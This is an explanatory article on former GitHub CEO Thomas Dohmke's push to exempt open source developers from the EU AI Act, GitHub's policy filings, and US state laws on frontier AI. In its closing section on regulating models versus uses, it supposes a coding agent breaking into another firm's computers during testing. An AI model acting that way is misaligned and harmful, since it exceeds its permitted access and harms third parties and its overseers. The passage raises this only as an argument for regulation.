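# Thomas Dohmke's view of AI regulation and developer responsibility

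## Who is Thomas Dohmke, and what rules was he responding to?

Thomas Dohmke is a German software developer and businessman who ran GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform for storing and sharing code, from November 2021 to 2025. He entered the debate about AI regulation in February 2023, when he went to Brussels and asked lawmakers to exempt open source developers from the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Open source software is published under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. During the same years GitHub was selling Copilot, an AI tool that writes code, and Dohmke spoke often about who should check the code such tools produce. He now runs Entire, a start-up for developers who work with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with little direction.

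### Career

Dohmke grew up in a small apartment in Marzahn, in East Berlin, before the Wall fell. In *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Generative AI-powered Developer Experiences*, an interview recorded in March 2023 by the venture capital firm Madrona, he traced his interest in programming to the computers in his school's geography lab, which he first used at 12 or 13, and to the Commodore 64 he bought later. He studied computer engineering in Berlin, earned a doctorate in Glasgow and built driver assistance systems at Mercedes. He went into the app business in 2008 because of Apple's App Store. His start-up, HockeyApp, made tools for mobile developers, and when Microsoft bought it in 2014 he moved to the United States.

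At Microsoft he led several teams that built developer tools, and he helped run the company's acquisition of GitHub. Microsoft paid $7.5 billion for it in 2018, according to the journalist Tom Warren, quoted in *GitHub CEO Resigns, Not Replaced* (2025). Dohmke became GitHub's chief product officer in 2021, according to Neowin's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke is leaving Microsoft* (2025), and took over as chief executive that November, when Nat Friedman left.

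Dohmke announced his departure on GitHub's blog in August 2025, saying that he wanted to be a founder again and would stay until the end of the year to help with the transition. Microsoft did not replace him, and GitHub became part of its CoreAI division. In February 2026, he introduced his new company and its $60 million in seed funding in *Hello Entire World* (Dohmke, 2026).

He introduced himself as a developer at the start of both the Brussels speech and the Madrona interview. He is one, and that matters to him, but by 2023 he also ran a large Microsoft subsidiary with its own stake in the law.

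### GitHub's two interests

Programmers keep a project on GitHub in a repository, a folder that records every change to the code. To change a project, someone submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before merging it into the main code. Most of this is free for volunteers. In its position paper on the law, *EU AI Act* (2022), GitHub reported 83 million developers worldwide, more than 22 million of them in Europe, and described itself as the largest platform of its kind. AI researchers also commonly publish the code behind their papers on GitHub.

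GitHub also worried about its own legal position as a host. The draft AI Act defined a "distributor" as anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who made an AI system available on the European market. GitHub asked lawmakers to make clear that code-sharing platforms were not distributors, and compared itself to a logistics firm that carries components between businesses. It also had a commercial reason to defend volunteers, since a code-sharing platform is less useful if people become afraid to share.

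The other interest was Copilot, a tool that works inside a developer's code editor and suggests the next line or block of code, which the developer can accept, edit or ignore. GitHub opened a test version in June 2021. SiliconANGLE's *GitHub's AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers* (2022) reported that GitHub put it on general sale a year later. GitHub (2022) priced it at $10 a month or $100 a year and made it free for verified students and maintainers of popular open source projects. By August 2025 it had more than 20 million users.

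In the Madrona interview, Dohmke gave an account of Copilot's origins that helps explain his later remarks about review. In 2020, GitHub's engineers collected about 230 coding exercises like those they would use in job interviews, removed the answers, and gave OpenAI's GPT-3 model 150 attempts at each. The model solved 92% of them. That was encouraging enough for GitHub to build a product, but a success rate over 150 attempts is a poor guide to how often a single suggestion is right. Developers using Copilot had to pick out the good suggestions themselves.

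These two interests were compatible. In Brussels, Dohmke wanted organisations that ship products to bear the burden of compliance, and these included GitHub, which sold Copilot. But the European Commission's list of high-risk areas did not include programming tools, so the heavy duties in its draft would not have applied to Copilot in its ordinary use. GitHub could therefore support rules for product makers with little added burden, while an exemption for open source would protect the community its platform depended on. This does not make Dohmke's argument wrong, but he had a stake in the outcome.

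### The AI Act in early 2023

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, each settle on their own version of such a proposal before negotiating with each other. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 (*Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act*, 2022), and Parliament's lead committees planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023. Dohmke spoke on 3 February, when Parliament could still change its text. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

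The proposal centred on four levels of risk. The examples below come from the European Commission's accompanying press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021).

| Risk level | Example | Consequence under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring of citizens by governments | A ban |
| High-risk | Software that sorts CVs for recruiters | Strict duties before the system goes on the market |
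| Transparency duties | A chatbot | People must know that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | A spam filter | No new duties |

The Commission expected the vast majority of AI systems to fall in the bottom row. Nearly all of the obligations applied to high-risk systems. A company with such a system would have to assess and reduce its risks, use good-quality data, keep logs, write detailed technical documentation, and design the system so that people could oversee it. A system would count as high-risk if it was a product that already needed an outside inspection under EU law, or a safety component of one. It would also count if it was used in one of the areas listed in an annex, such as education, employment, credit or policing.

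Most of these duties fell on the provider. The European Commission's (2021) proposal defined a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, to put it on the market or into service under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". A deployer is whoever uses the system professionally. The 2021 draft confusingly calls this role the "user", even though it excludes people who use AI privately. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting program to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

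The words "free of charge" were a concern for open source developers because the definition covers individuals as well as companies, so a volunteer who gives a program away could be a provider. In the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* and the draft articles that follow it, making a system available on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", which excludes much hobby work. But the definition of putting a system into service, the other way to become a provider, had no such condition, and the draft had no exemption for open source. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a research group, noted that the first version did not mention open source.

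A late addition turned this discomfort into alarm. The Commission had written its draft around systems with a particular purpose, and the draft had no rules for general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many different tasks and that other people can build into many products. In May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT made the subject famous, the French government introduced a definition of such systems while it chaired the Council's meetings. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported that the definition expressly covered systems released as open source software.

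The Council's final text would extend certain requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones, because a company might build them into a high-risk product. GitHub particularly disliked a sentence in an earlier Council draft, from September 2022, that would have applied the requirements even to a pre-trained model that somebody else was going to fine-tune (train further on new data for a new task). GitHub warned that this could apply to researchers and individual developers who published a model with no intention of selling anything.

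The Council had softened its own rule considerably. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) explains that the requirements would not apply directly. The Commission would first have to consult, study the likely effects and then decide in a further legal act how to adapt them. The Council also exempted systems used solely for research and development. A volunteer in early 2023 therefore could not know exactly what the duties would be, or whether posting a model on a public website still counted as research. The complaint was mostly about that uncertainty, which is harder on a person without a lawyer than on a company with a legal department. Slashdot's *GitHub CEO On Why Open Source Developers Should Be Exempt* excerpts TechCrunch's report on Dohmke's speech, which cites critics who also concluded that legal liability for general-purpose AI would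 favour the big technology firms.

### Risk-based and use-focused rules

People on all sides of this dispute tend to blur the distinction between risk-based and use-focused regulation. Risk-based rules get stricter as the harm an AI system could do increases. Use-focused rules apply to what a system is used for, not to the underlying model or code. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) was both, as it aimed to address "risks of specific uses of AI".

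A text classifier is a program that learns from examples to sort writing into categories. A hobbyist might build one to separate newsletters from personal email and publish the code. This is close to a spam filter, so it carries minimal risk and no duties. If a software firm then adapts the code to select job applicants for interviews and sells the result to employers, it becomes a high-risk system, because the annex to the proposal, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, covers AI intended for "recruitment or selection of natural persons". The firm has to manage the risks, document the system and provide for human oversight. The technique is the same, but the "intended purpose" has changed. The final Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, defines that term as the use the provider intends, judged by its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

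A rule can be risk-based without being use-focused. For example, the final Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) explains this threshold for programmers. The duties are stricter because these models are presumed to be more dangerous, but they apply however the model is used.

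BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, objected to the Council's addition in late 2022, arguing that broad rules for general-purpose AI went against "the logic of the risk-based approach". Strictly, the rules went against the focus on use. The hobbyist's email classifier was too narrow to count as general-purpose, but someone who published an open language model could acquire duties before anybody had decided what to do with it.

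Use-focused rules appeal to people who write and share components because the duties go to whoever knows the setting, and a person who publishes a tool does not answer for every later use of it. Within months of the proposal, the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) identified a weakness in this approach in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. If everything depends on the intended purpose, a vendor can sell a general system, declare no harmful intention, and let the customer reconfigure it. They made the point about the ban on manipulative AI, which they expected to have little practical effect. They foresaw a similar evasion on social scoring, with vendors blaming their customers, customers replying that the score had never settled the matter, and nobody clearly liable. So there was a serious case for placing some duties on the people who make general-purpose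 systems. The difficulty was to do that without imposing the same duties on a student with a repository as on a company with a billion-euro product.

### Dohmke's words and GitHub's

Dohmke's personal record on regulation is thin, consisting mainly of interview remarks and the Brussels speech, which was published on GitHub's blog as *Europe's chance to be a leader in the age of AI*. He told the audience that he had never given remarks on public policy before. The speech takes about seven minutes to read, makes its request in general terms, and proposes no legal text. Near the middle, he promoted Copilot, which he said let developers write code in half the time.

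The detailed proposals are GitHub's. Its October 2022 position paper, which makes five recommendations and suggests wording for the articles, lists no author. In July 2023 Shelley McKinley, GitHub's chief legal officer, made the case in Fortune (2023). The company treated all of this as one campaign. A later GitHub post, *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, presents Dohmke's speech as building on the recommendations the company had already sent to Parliament, and the published speech opens with a link to the company's policy paper. Dohmke probably agreed with the general direction of these documents, but that doesn't mean he endorsed each clause, especially where GitHub asked for something narrower than he did on stage.

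Dohmke is more personal in the interviews, and he talks more about how developers should work with AI than about law. The interviews were also friendly. Madrona's interviewer introduced him as a close friend and did not press him, and three years later the firm invested in Entire.

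## Why did he want open source developers exempt from the AI Act?

At the EU Open Source Policy Summit in Brussels on 3 February 2023, Dohmke argued that open source developers are often volunteers without the budget or staff to comply with a product law. He said the duties should go to the organisations that ship products.

### The argument in the speech

In the text that GitHub published, Dohmke said the AI Act "could well set the precedent for how the world regulates AI", so it had to be fair to the open source community. He argued that AI depends on open source. Developers build nearly all AI with frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, free libraries of code for training and running models, and they now share the models too. He also thought open source gave Europe a chance in the AI industry, though he admitted it was often true that only the US and China can lead it.

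Dohmke's case for an exemption was short and came last. He called open source "a community of people" and argued that its contributors are often volunteers, many of them working two jobs, who rarely profit from their code and have no compliance departments. He concluded in the published text that "the compliance burden should fall on entities shipping products". When he spoke, according to the TechCrunch report excerpted on Slashdot, he said "companies that are shipping products" instead. The published wording is broader because it includes entities that are not companies, such as universities and charities.

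Dohmke's main figure, which he credited to a 2021 study by the Brussels think tank OpenForum Europe, was that open source software contributes up to 95 billion euros to the EU's GDP. Two months later, GitHub and seven other organisations, including OpenForum Europe, cited the same research in Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption* (2023), a letter to members of the European Parliament, but gave the full range of 65 to 95 billion euros. The estimate covers all open source software, and Dohmke acknowledged that it predated the recent wave of AI. He also said that AI would add over 15 trillion to the world economy by 2030, citing only "estimates".

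These sums show that open source is worth protecting, but not that its developers should be exempt. Dohmke compared the 95 billion to the air and water transport industries combined, and both are heavily regulated. His argument for the exemption depends on his claim about who the developers are.

### GitHub's narrower request

Dohmke's statement "I believe that open source developers should be exempt from the AI Act" had no conditions, but GitHub's position paper of October 2022 proposed a more limited exemption. Under GitHub's proposal, the Act would not apply to open source AI systems until someone put them into service or on the market "as a high risk AI system or in return for payment", which included fees for technical support. A volunteer who gave away a finished program for sorting job applications would have been exempt under Dohmke's wording but not under GitHub's. The company also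 wanted to avoid a "perverse incentive" to open source a system just to escape the rules.

The April 2023 letter made the same argument. Parliament's draft already exempted open source, except for commercial and high-risk systems, and the signatories called much of this "well-reasoned". They objected to a sentence that also excluded general-purpose models from the exemption. One signatory, the non-profit research group EleutherAI, had released 154 versions of each of 16 language models so that scientists could study how models change during training. The letter warned that this project would need nearly 2,500 entries in an EU database under the draft.

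In July 2023, as Parliament and the Council began to negotiate the final text, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* set out five requests. They came from GitHub, Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), EleutherAI, Creative Commons, Open Future and LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data.

| Request | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | Parliament used the term without settling which parts of a system it covered |
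| Make clear that open collaboration and posting components in public repositories do not bring developers under the Act | Sharing code could otherwise count as putting a product on the market |
| Support a European AI Office that works with the open source community | Regulators needed expertise and advice from outside large companies |
| Let researchers do limited testing in real-world conditions | Parliament's text appeared to rule out public demos, which help outsiders find faults |
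| Scale the duties on "foundation models", large models that others adapt to many tasks | Volunteer groups could not run a quality management system or guarantee ten years of record-keeping |

In its last request, the coalition accepted that every foundation model on the market or in service, open or closed, should meet baseline requirements on transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment. It wanted heavier duties only for models that were commercially deployed or passed some threshold. It also asked that posting a model in a repository not count as putting it on the market, so a volunteer who only shared a model would still have had none of these duties.

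GitHub later said it had asked Parliament for a "tailored exemption". Dohmke probably meant that too, but journalists repeated the blanket statement, which left out the limits described in the paper.

### His own example

Dohmke's main example of European open source AI was Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. By his account, researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich released it in August 2022 with the support of an open source collaborative, a German non-profit and two companies. Training it took thousands of processors and cost over 500,000 euros. Open source developers then made it efficient enough to run on a smartphone.

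The developers who shrank the model fit his description of people working in their spare time, but the organisations that trained it do not. They had money, staff and institutional backing, and any of them could have written some documentation. Yet they were not obviously "shipping products" either, because they had published a model for anyone to download. Lawmakers can apply Dohmke's principle to a volunteer or to a company selling an app, but it is little help with a well-funded group that gives away a powerful component.

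This group owns a substantial share of the most popular projects. In the July coalition paper's count of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub, nine belonged to individuals, nine to academic organisations and start-ups, and two to large technology companies. "A community of people" therefore describes less than half of the most influential projects. These projects are hardly typical of the nearly 1.8 million machine learning repositories on the site, and individuals may well own most of the rest.

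The coalition used Stable Diffusion to argue for openness. An app called Lensa, which turned personal photos into glamorous illustrations, relied on the model and produced sexualised images of women. LAION had published the training data, so a journalist could search it and find specific pictures that encouraged this behaviour. Nobody outside the company could have done so with a closed model. That is a good argument for publishing training data, but the example also weakens the case for a rule that places every duty on whoever ships the product. Lensa's maker could filter the results or switch models, but the cause was in data that others had collected and used before the app existed.

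### What the law adopted

The final Act treats AI systems and general-purpose models separately, and Article 2(12) contains the exemption for open source systems. The current wording, shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, exempts systems released under free and open source licences unless they are high-risk, are used for banned practices, or have transparency duties, as chatbots do. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by another law firm, calls the exemption "surprisingly limited", because the excluded groups carry most of the obligations and other systems, such as spam filters, had almost none to begin with.

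Article 25(4) does more for people who write components. A company that provides a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and help it needs from them. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this requirement does not apply to people who publish tools or components under an open source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

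Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 53* partly exempts those models. The provider of an open model need not write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on it, but must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. These two duties remain because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, releasing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the data used to train it. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to affect the whole EU market.

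The open source exceptions also depend on whether a component is monetised, much as GitHub had proposed. The European Commission's *Recital 103* withholds them from components that someone sells or otherwise monetises, for instance through paid support or by using personal data for unrelated purposes. It makes an exception for deals between very small firms, and posting a component in an open repository does not in itself count as monetising it.

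The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set computation thresholds for these categories. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is roughly the computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission changed the figure after a consultation because several smaller models on its list of examples came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them purely for research. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will follow them when enforcing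 it.

An amending law signed on 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed some of the Act's original dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the law, puts the delay at 16 months for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's annex and 12 months for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of fines, with an extra year for models already on the market before the duties began. So some publishers of open models already have obligations, while a company selling hiring software, which Dohmke wanted to carry the burden, has another year before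 its main ones start.

### Three cases

Suppose a student trains the email classifier from the earlier example for a thesis, and publishes the code and the trained model under an open source licence. The classifier is too narrow to be a general-purpose model and its use carries little risk, so Article 2(12) applies and the student has no obligations under the Act. Recital 89 encourages but does not require such developers to add a model card, a short description of what a model does and where it fails.

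The answer is less certain if the thesis is about sorting job applications, because hiring is a high-risk use. Posting the program online would not normally place it on the market, since a thesis is not a commercial activity. But if the student gives it to a local employer to use, that could count as putting it into service, which does not require commercial activity. The student could then be the provider of a high-risk system despite earning nothing from it. The Act's research exemption covers only systems developed and put into service solely for science. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that lawmakers wrote the Act without considering researchers' habit of publishing code and models alongside papers.

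Suppose a company turns the student's email classifier into hiring software, as in the earlier example. The company has the duties of a high-risk provider, and it cannot use Article 25(4) to make the student sign an agreement or supply documents. If the student's notes are poor, the company must test the classifier itself or use something else. This is almost exactly the division of labour that Dohmke asked for, and McKinley, GitHub's legal chief, called it appropriate in Fortune. If the student charged the company for support, the open source exceptions might no longer apply, which would change this division.

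A company that releases a large open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, is in a different position. Suppose it trained a language model with 6 × 10^24 operations and uploaded it to a public repository. The European Commission's guidelines list such an upload as an example of placing a model on the market, and treat the developer, not the hosting site, as the provider. This benefits GitHub as a host, but the coalition had wanted the opposite rule for uploads. Under the draft exemption of March 2023, making a component available in an open repository would not have counted as placing it on the market.

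If the licence is truly open and the company does not monetise the model, the company can skip the technical documentation, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. If training the model had taken more than 10^25 operations, the company would also have to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. If the hiring company builds on this model instead of the student's classifier, the duty to agree on information and assistance applies whatever the licence.

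Volunteers who fine-tune the model are largely safe from a provider's obligations. In the Commission's view, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original training computation, here 2 × 10^24 operations, which is more than any hobbyist has. Even above that threshold, the documentation need only cover the changes.

### Openwashing

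A loose exemption gives companies a reason to call restricted models open source, a practice known as openwashing. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, names Meta's Llama models as an example in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules*. It also hosts the most detailed complaint, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI*, a letter that 31 members of the European Parliament sent to the Commission in April 2025. Three of them, Brando Benifei, Sergey Lagodinsky and Axel Voss, were among the four recipients of GitHub's letter two years earlier.

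The members pointed to Llama's licence, in which Meta prohibited using the models to train other AI systems and required developers of highly successful Llama-based products to negotiate a special licence. They also complained that large companies were withholding code and information about training data. Smaller firms building on such a model would struggle to check it for bias or copyright problems, even though the Act made them responsible for the finished system.

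The Commission addressed the licensing complaint three months later, in guidelines that rule out the exemption for any licence that forbids commercial use, prohibits redistribution or requires further permission once a product passes a certain number of users. The guidelines do not name Llama, but a licence with the terms the members described would not qualify. The Commission does allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights. The Open Source Initiative is stricter, holding that open source means freedom to use software for any purpose. It also argues that a ban on certain uses is unenforceable, since a later user can remove or ignore it.

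The members got much less on training data. Article 53(2) requires a provider to publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use, but not the data. Information about the data has to come from the public summary, and a summary would not have let a journalist search for the pictures behind Lensa's results.

Still, a company gains little from openwashing under the final rules. It avoids preparing two sets of documents and, if it is based outside the EU, appointing a European representative, but it avoids neither duty if the model has systemic risk. A company would have gained much more from the exemption as Dohmke worded it in Brussels, which set no conditions on the licence, the model's size or its funding.

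### Other software laws

Dohmke also told the summit that GitHub was speaking up for developers "as the EU considers CE marks for software". A CE mark is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. The proposed Cyber Resilience Act would extend the mark to software security, and a new Product Liability Directive would settle who pays when defective software causes harm.

The Commission's 2022 drafts of both laws, which GitHub quoted in its position paper, exempted open source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that built such software into a product had to make sure the whole product complied, and the volunteer who wrote it had no duty to help. The EU adopted both laws in 2024 and kept the exemption. Dohmke was therefore asking for the treatment that software developers were already getting elsewhere in EU law. The AI Act largely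 exempted ordinary open source components, but not general-purpose models.

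## Did he support regulating AI, and how did he compare Europe with the United States?

Dohmke supported the AI Act as long as it was fair to open source developers. He never said in any detail what duties other companies should have, and GitHub's legal and policy staff made the fuller case for regulation. He compared the technology industries of Europe and the United States, not their laws.

### Dohmke's own statements

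In Brussels, Dohmke presented the Act as an opportunity. In the text that GitHub published, he said it could "solidify Europe's leadership in open, values-based artificial intelligence", and he told the audience that the US and China "don't have to win it all". He did not ask lawmakers to drop the law. But he wanted an exemption from a bill that would probably pass, so he had good reason to be polite about the rest of it.

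By the summer he sounded more worried, at least in a journalist's account. Chris O'Brien interviewed him in June 2023 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. According to O'Brien (2023), in *Viva Tech*, Dohmke worried that a rush to regulate would leave Europe behind, and argued that fear of AI could undermine the good it might do. O'Brien paraphrases Dohmke in his written summary and does not quote him. Parliament had adopted its version of the Act, which added duties for foundation models, eight days before O'Brien's piece appeared, so Dohmke may have been worried about those duties rather than regulation in general.

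His next remark on the subject came in August 2024, in Patel's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke says the AI industry needs competition to thrive*. He said that GitHub had always been committed to working with regulators and to "fighting for the rights of open-source maintainers with the European Commission". He was answering a question about programmers who were angry that GitHub had trained Copilot on their code, and was listing what GitHub had done for them. He did not say what he thought of the finished law.

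Two months later, he gave a talk at the TEDAI conference in Vienna titled *Can Europe win the age of AI?* (Dohmke, 2024). According to TED's description, he compared Europe's technology ecosystems with those in the US and explained three shifts that would help Europe thrive. The description does not mention regulation.

Dohmke seems to have made no public comment on the main American measures of the period. These were President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, California's safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, and a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. He also does not seem to have publicly judged the AI Act after its adoption. GitHub commented on some of these measures, but its comments are not evidence of his own views.

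### McKinley's case for risk-based rules

McKinley (2023), GitHub's chief legal officer, was much more explicit about why AI needed regulation. In *The EU A.I. Act can get democratic control of artificial intelligence*, she argued that irresponsible development and use could cause harm, from biased decisions about jobs and education to the spread of misinformation. She wanted duties to vary with the system and its use, and she expected AI laws around the world to share this risk-based approach. Canada was already working on a similar bill. In the US, Senator Chuck Schumer was planning forums on a federal framework, and she asked the organisers to invite open source developers.

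Her main concern was Parliament's new duties for foundation models. She thought it unclear how volunteers, academics and non-profits could meet "obligations tailored for products". But she did not reject such duties outright, and asked only that they be practicable and "calibrated to model risk level". This was a concession, since a law focused strictly on how AI is used would impose no duties on models themselves.

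She was more guarded about SB 1047, which would have required safeguards for the largest models. She took no clear side in Tech Brew's *How big new AI regulatory pushes could affect open source*, a September 2024 interview published while the bill was awaiting the governor's signature. She said GitHub had held an open discussion about the bill in San Francisco, and that rules must be clear even if they aren't easy to follow. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of that month.

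McKinley also correctly predicted "a slew" of state bills and no comprehensive federal law within a year. She doubted Congress would pass one because it had long failed to pass a privacy law. She thought the EU was still ahead, though she said it "remains to be seen" whether the AI Act had done enough for open source, since officials had yet to write much of the detail.

### GitHub's filing on open model weights

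Biden's executive order led the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, to ask for comments on powerful open-weight models. GitHub (2024) replied that March in a filing signed by Mike Linksvayer and Peter Cihon of its policy staff.

The argument starts from the difference between a model and a system. A model's parameters, or weights, do nothing until somebody builds them into a program, which might include filters that block dangerous requests or tools that let the model do more. The same model can be fairly safe in one program and dangerous in another, so GitHub wanted governments to evaluate and regulate the whole system.

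GitHub then divided the risks by the user's intention. Reckless use means relying on an untrustworthy system, as when an employer uses biased hiring software. Malicious use means causing harm deliberately, such as through fraud, hacking or designing weapons. GitHub argued that open weights add no risk of reckless use compared with a closed model. It said they may reduce that risk if the developer also publishes documentation and data, because people building on the model can then check whether it suits the job. GitHub wanted regulators to address harm from reckless use first, since it was already happening.

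Malicious use was a harder problem for GitHub's argument, and the company admitted that open weights add some risk. A fraudster who downloads a model can leave out the filters and monitoring that a company selling access would often have. GitHub argued that regulators should count only the marginal risk, meaning the harm that open release makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, books and search engines. Open weights give little to a government that wants a powerful model for hacking, because it can train its own, but a criminal gang might not be able to, so the weights could help it. In that case GitHub wanted evidence about every step between having the model and doing the harm. To make a weapon, the gang would also have to build it physically, though GitHub acknowledged that cyberattacks have no such barrier.

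GitHub added that American restrictions would not stop criminals from using models released in other countries, but would limit lawful use at home. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open models, and that governments should instead regulate reckless use, plan for malicious use through criminal justice and emergency policy, and invest in defences such as cybersecurity. GitHub wrote in a shorter version for the public, *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI*, that restricting models would probably "inhibit beneficial use more than prevent criminal abuse".

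GitHub based this conclusion on the evidence available in early 2024 and left open the possibility of revising it. It conceded that a released model "cannot be fully recalled", suggested that developers consider releasing new kinds of model in stages, and asked US agencies to say what level of performance might weigh against open release. GitHub also argued that a scarcity of machine learning expertise limited how many people could adapt an open model for crime, but that premise is weaker now that coding agents can do some of the work.

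GitHub also thought that regulators should closely scrutinize services that let ordinary people run a model, especially those that generate deepfakes. It said that it did not make open models directly usable itself. But by August, it had launched GitHub Models, where developers could send prompts to models from Meta, OpenAI and others. This testing tool for programmers is very different from a deepfake app, but it put GitHub in the part of the market that it wanted regulators to watch.

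### California's and New York's laws

In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, a successor to the vetoed bill. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls it the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI systems. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the act into line with California's law.

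| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Safety framework | Must publish one | Must publish one |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

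New York originally planned a second test that would have limited the law to models costing more than $100 million to train. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version uses California's definition instead. New York's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation.

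SB 53 also protects employees who report safety violations, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Every frontier developer, including smaller companies, must publish a transparency report with the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The EU, by contrast, requires similar disclosures to regulators.

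SB 53 and the RAISE Act both spare individuals, as Dohmke wanted, but they do so by setting a threshold for training computation. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the definition of a frontier developer as "a person who has trained" a frontier model. That could in principle be a volunteer, but no volunteer can afford the 10^26 operations needed to reach the threshold. This threshold is ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and about 17 times the computation behind the open-weight model in the earlier example. The company that released that model would have duties in Europe but none under either state law.

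An older California law may apply to smaller developers. According to the official summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), it requires anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since 2022 to post documentation about its training data. The summary mentions no minimum size.

The state laws differ more from Dohmke's principle in what they regulate. He wanted the burden to fall on "entities shipping products", whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to the company that trained the model, whatever its customers do with it. A firm that builds hiring software on somebody else's model is shipping a product but has no duties under either law. Many frontier developers also sell products, though, so his principle would often cover the same companies.

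This difference also complicates a recent comparison between Europe and the US. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, argued in September 2026 that the US was reaching the same protections through courts and state law. That is partly true for the most powerful models, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act have nothing like the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. The EU has yet to apply those duties.

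### Should the law regulate models or uses?

The best reason to regulate models is that some harm can happen before anyone has chosen a use for them. If an unreleased coding agent breaks into another firm's computers during testing, there is no customer or intended purpose for a regulator to classify. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the European debate over who is responsible for harm during testing and before commercial deployment.

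California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) covers this period. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Legislators similarly wrote in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models".

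Companies also reuse frontier models across many applications, as Brookings points out. A fault in one model can show up in hundreds of products, whose makers usually cannot retrain it. Rules about how models are used also work only on people who intend to comply, such as a hospital that documents its use of a model, and not on a criminal who has downloaded the weights. If such criminals are the main danger, the regulator's best chance to act is before the developer releases the model.

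Supporters of use-focused rules can reply, as GitHub did, that testing a model by itself cannot show how dangerous it will be, because other people will later add tools that make it more capable. That is a fair objection to relying on model tests, but it is also a reason for caution about open release, since a developer cannot take the weights back if the model later becomes more dangerous. The supporters' stronger reply is that training computation is a crude measure of danger, and that restricting a model affects all of its lawful users, while a rule about deepfake apps affects only the people who make or use them.

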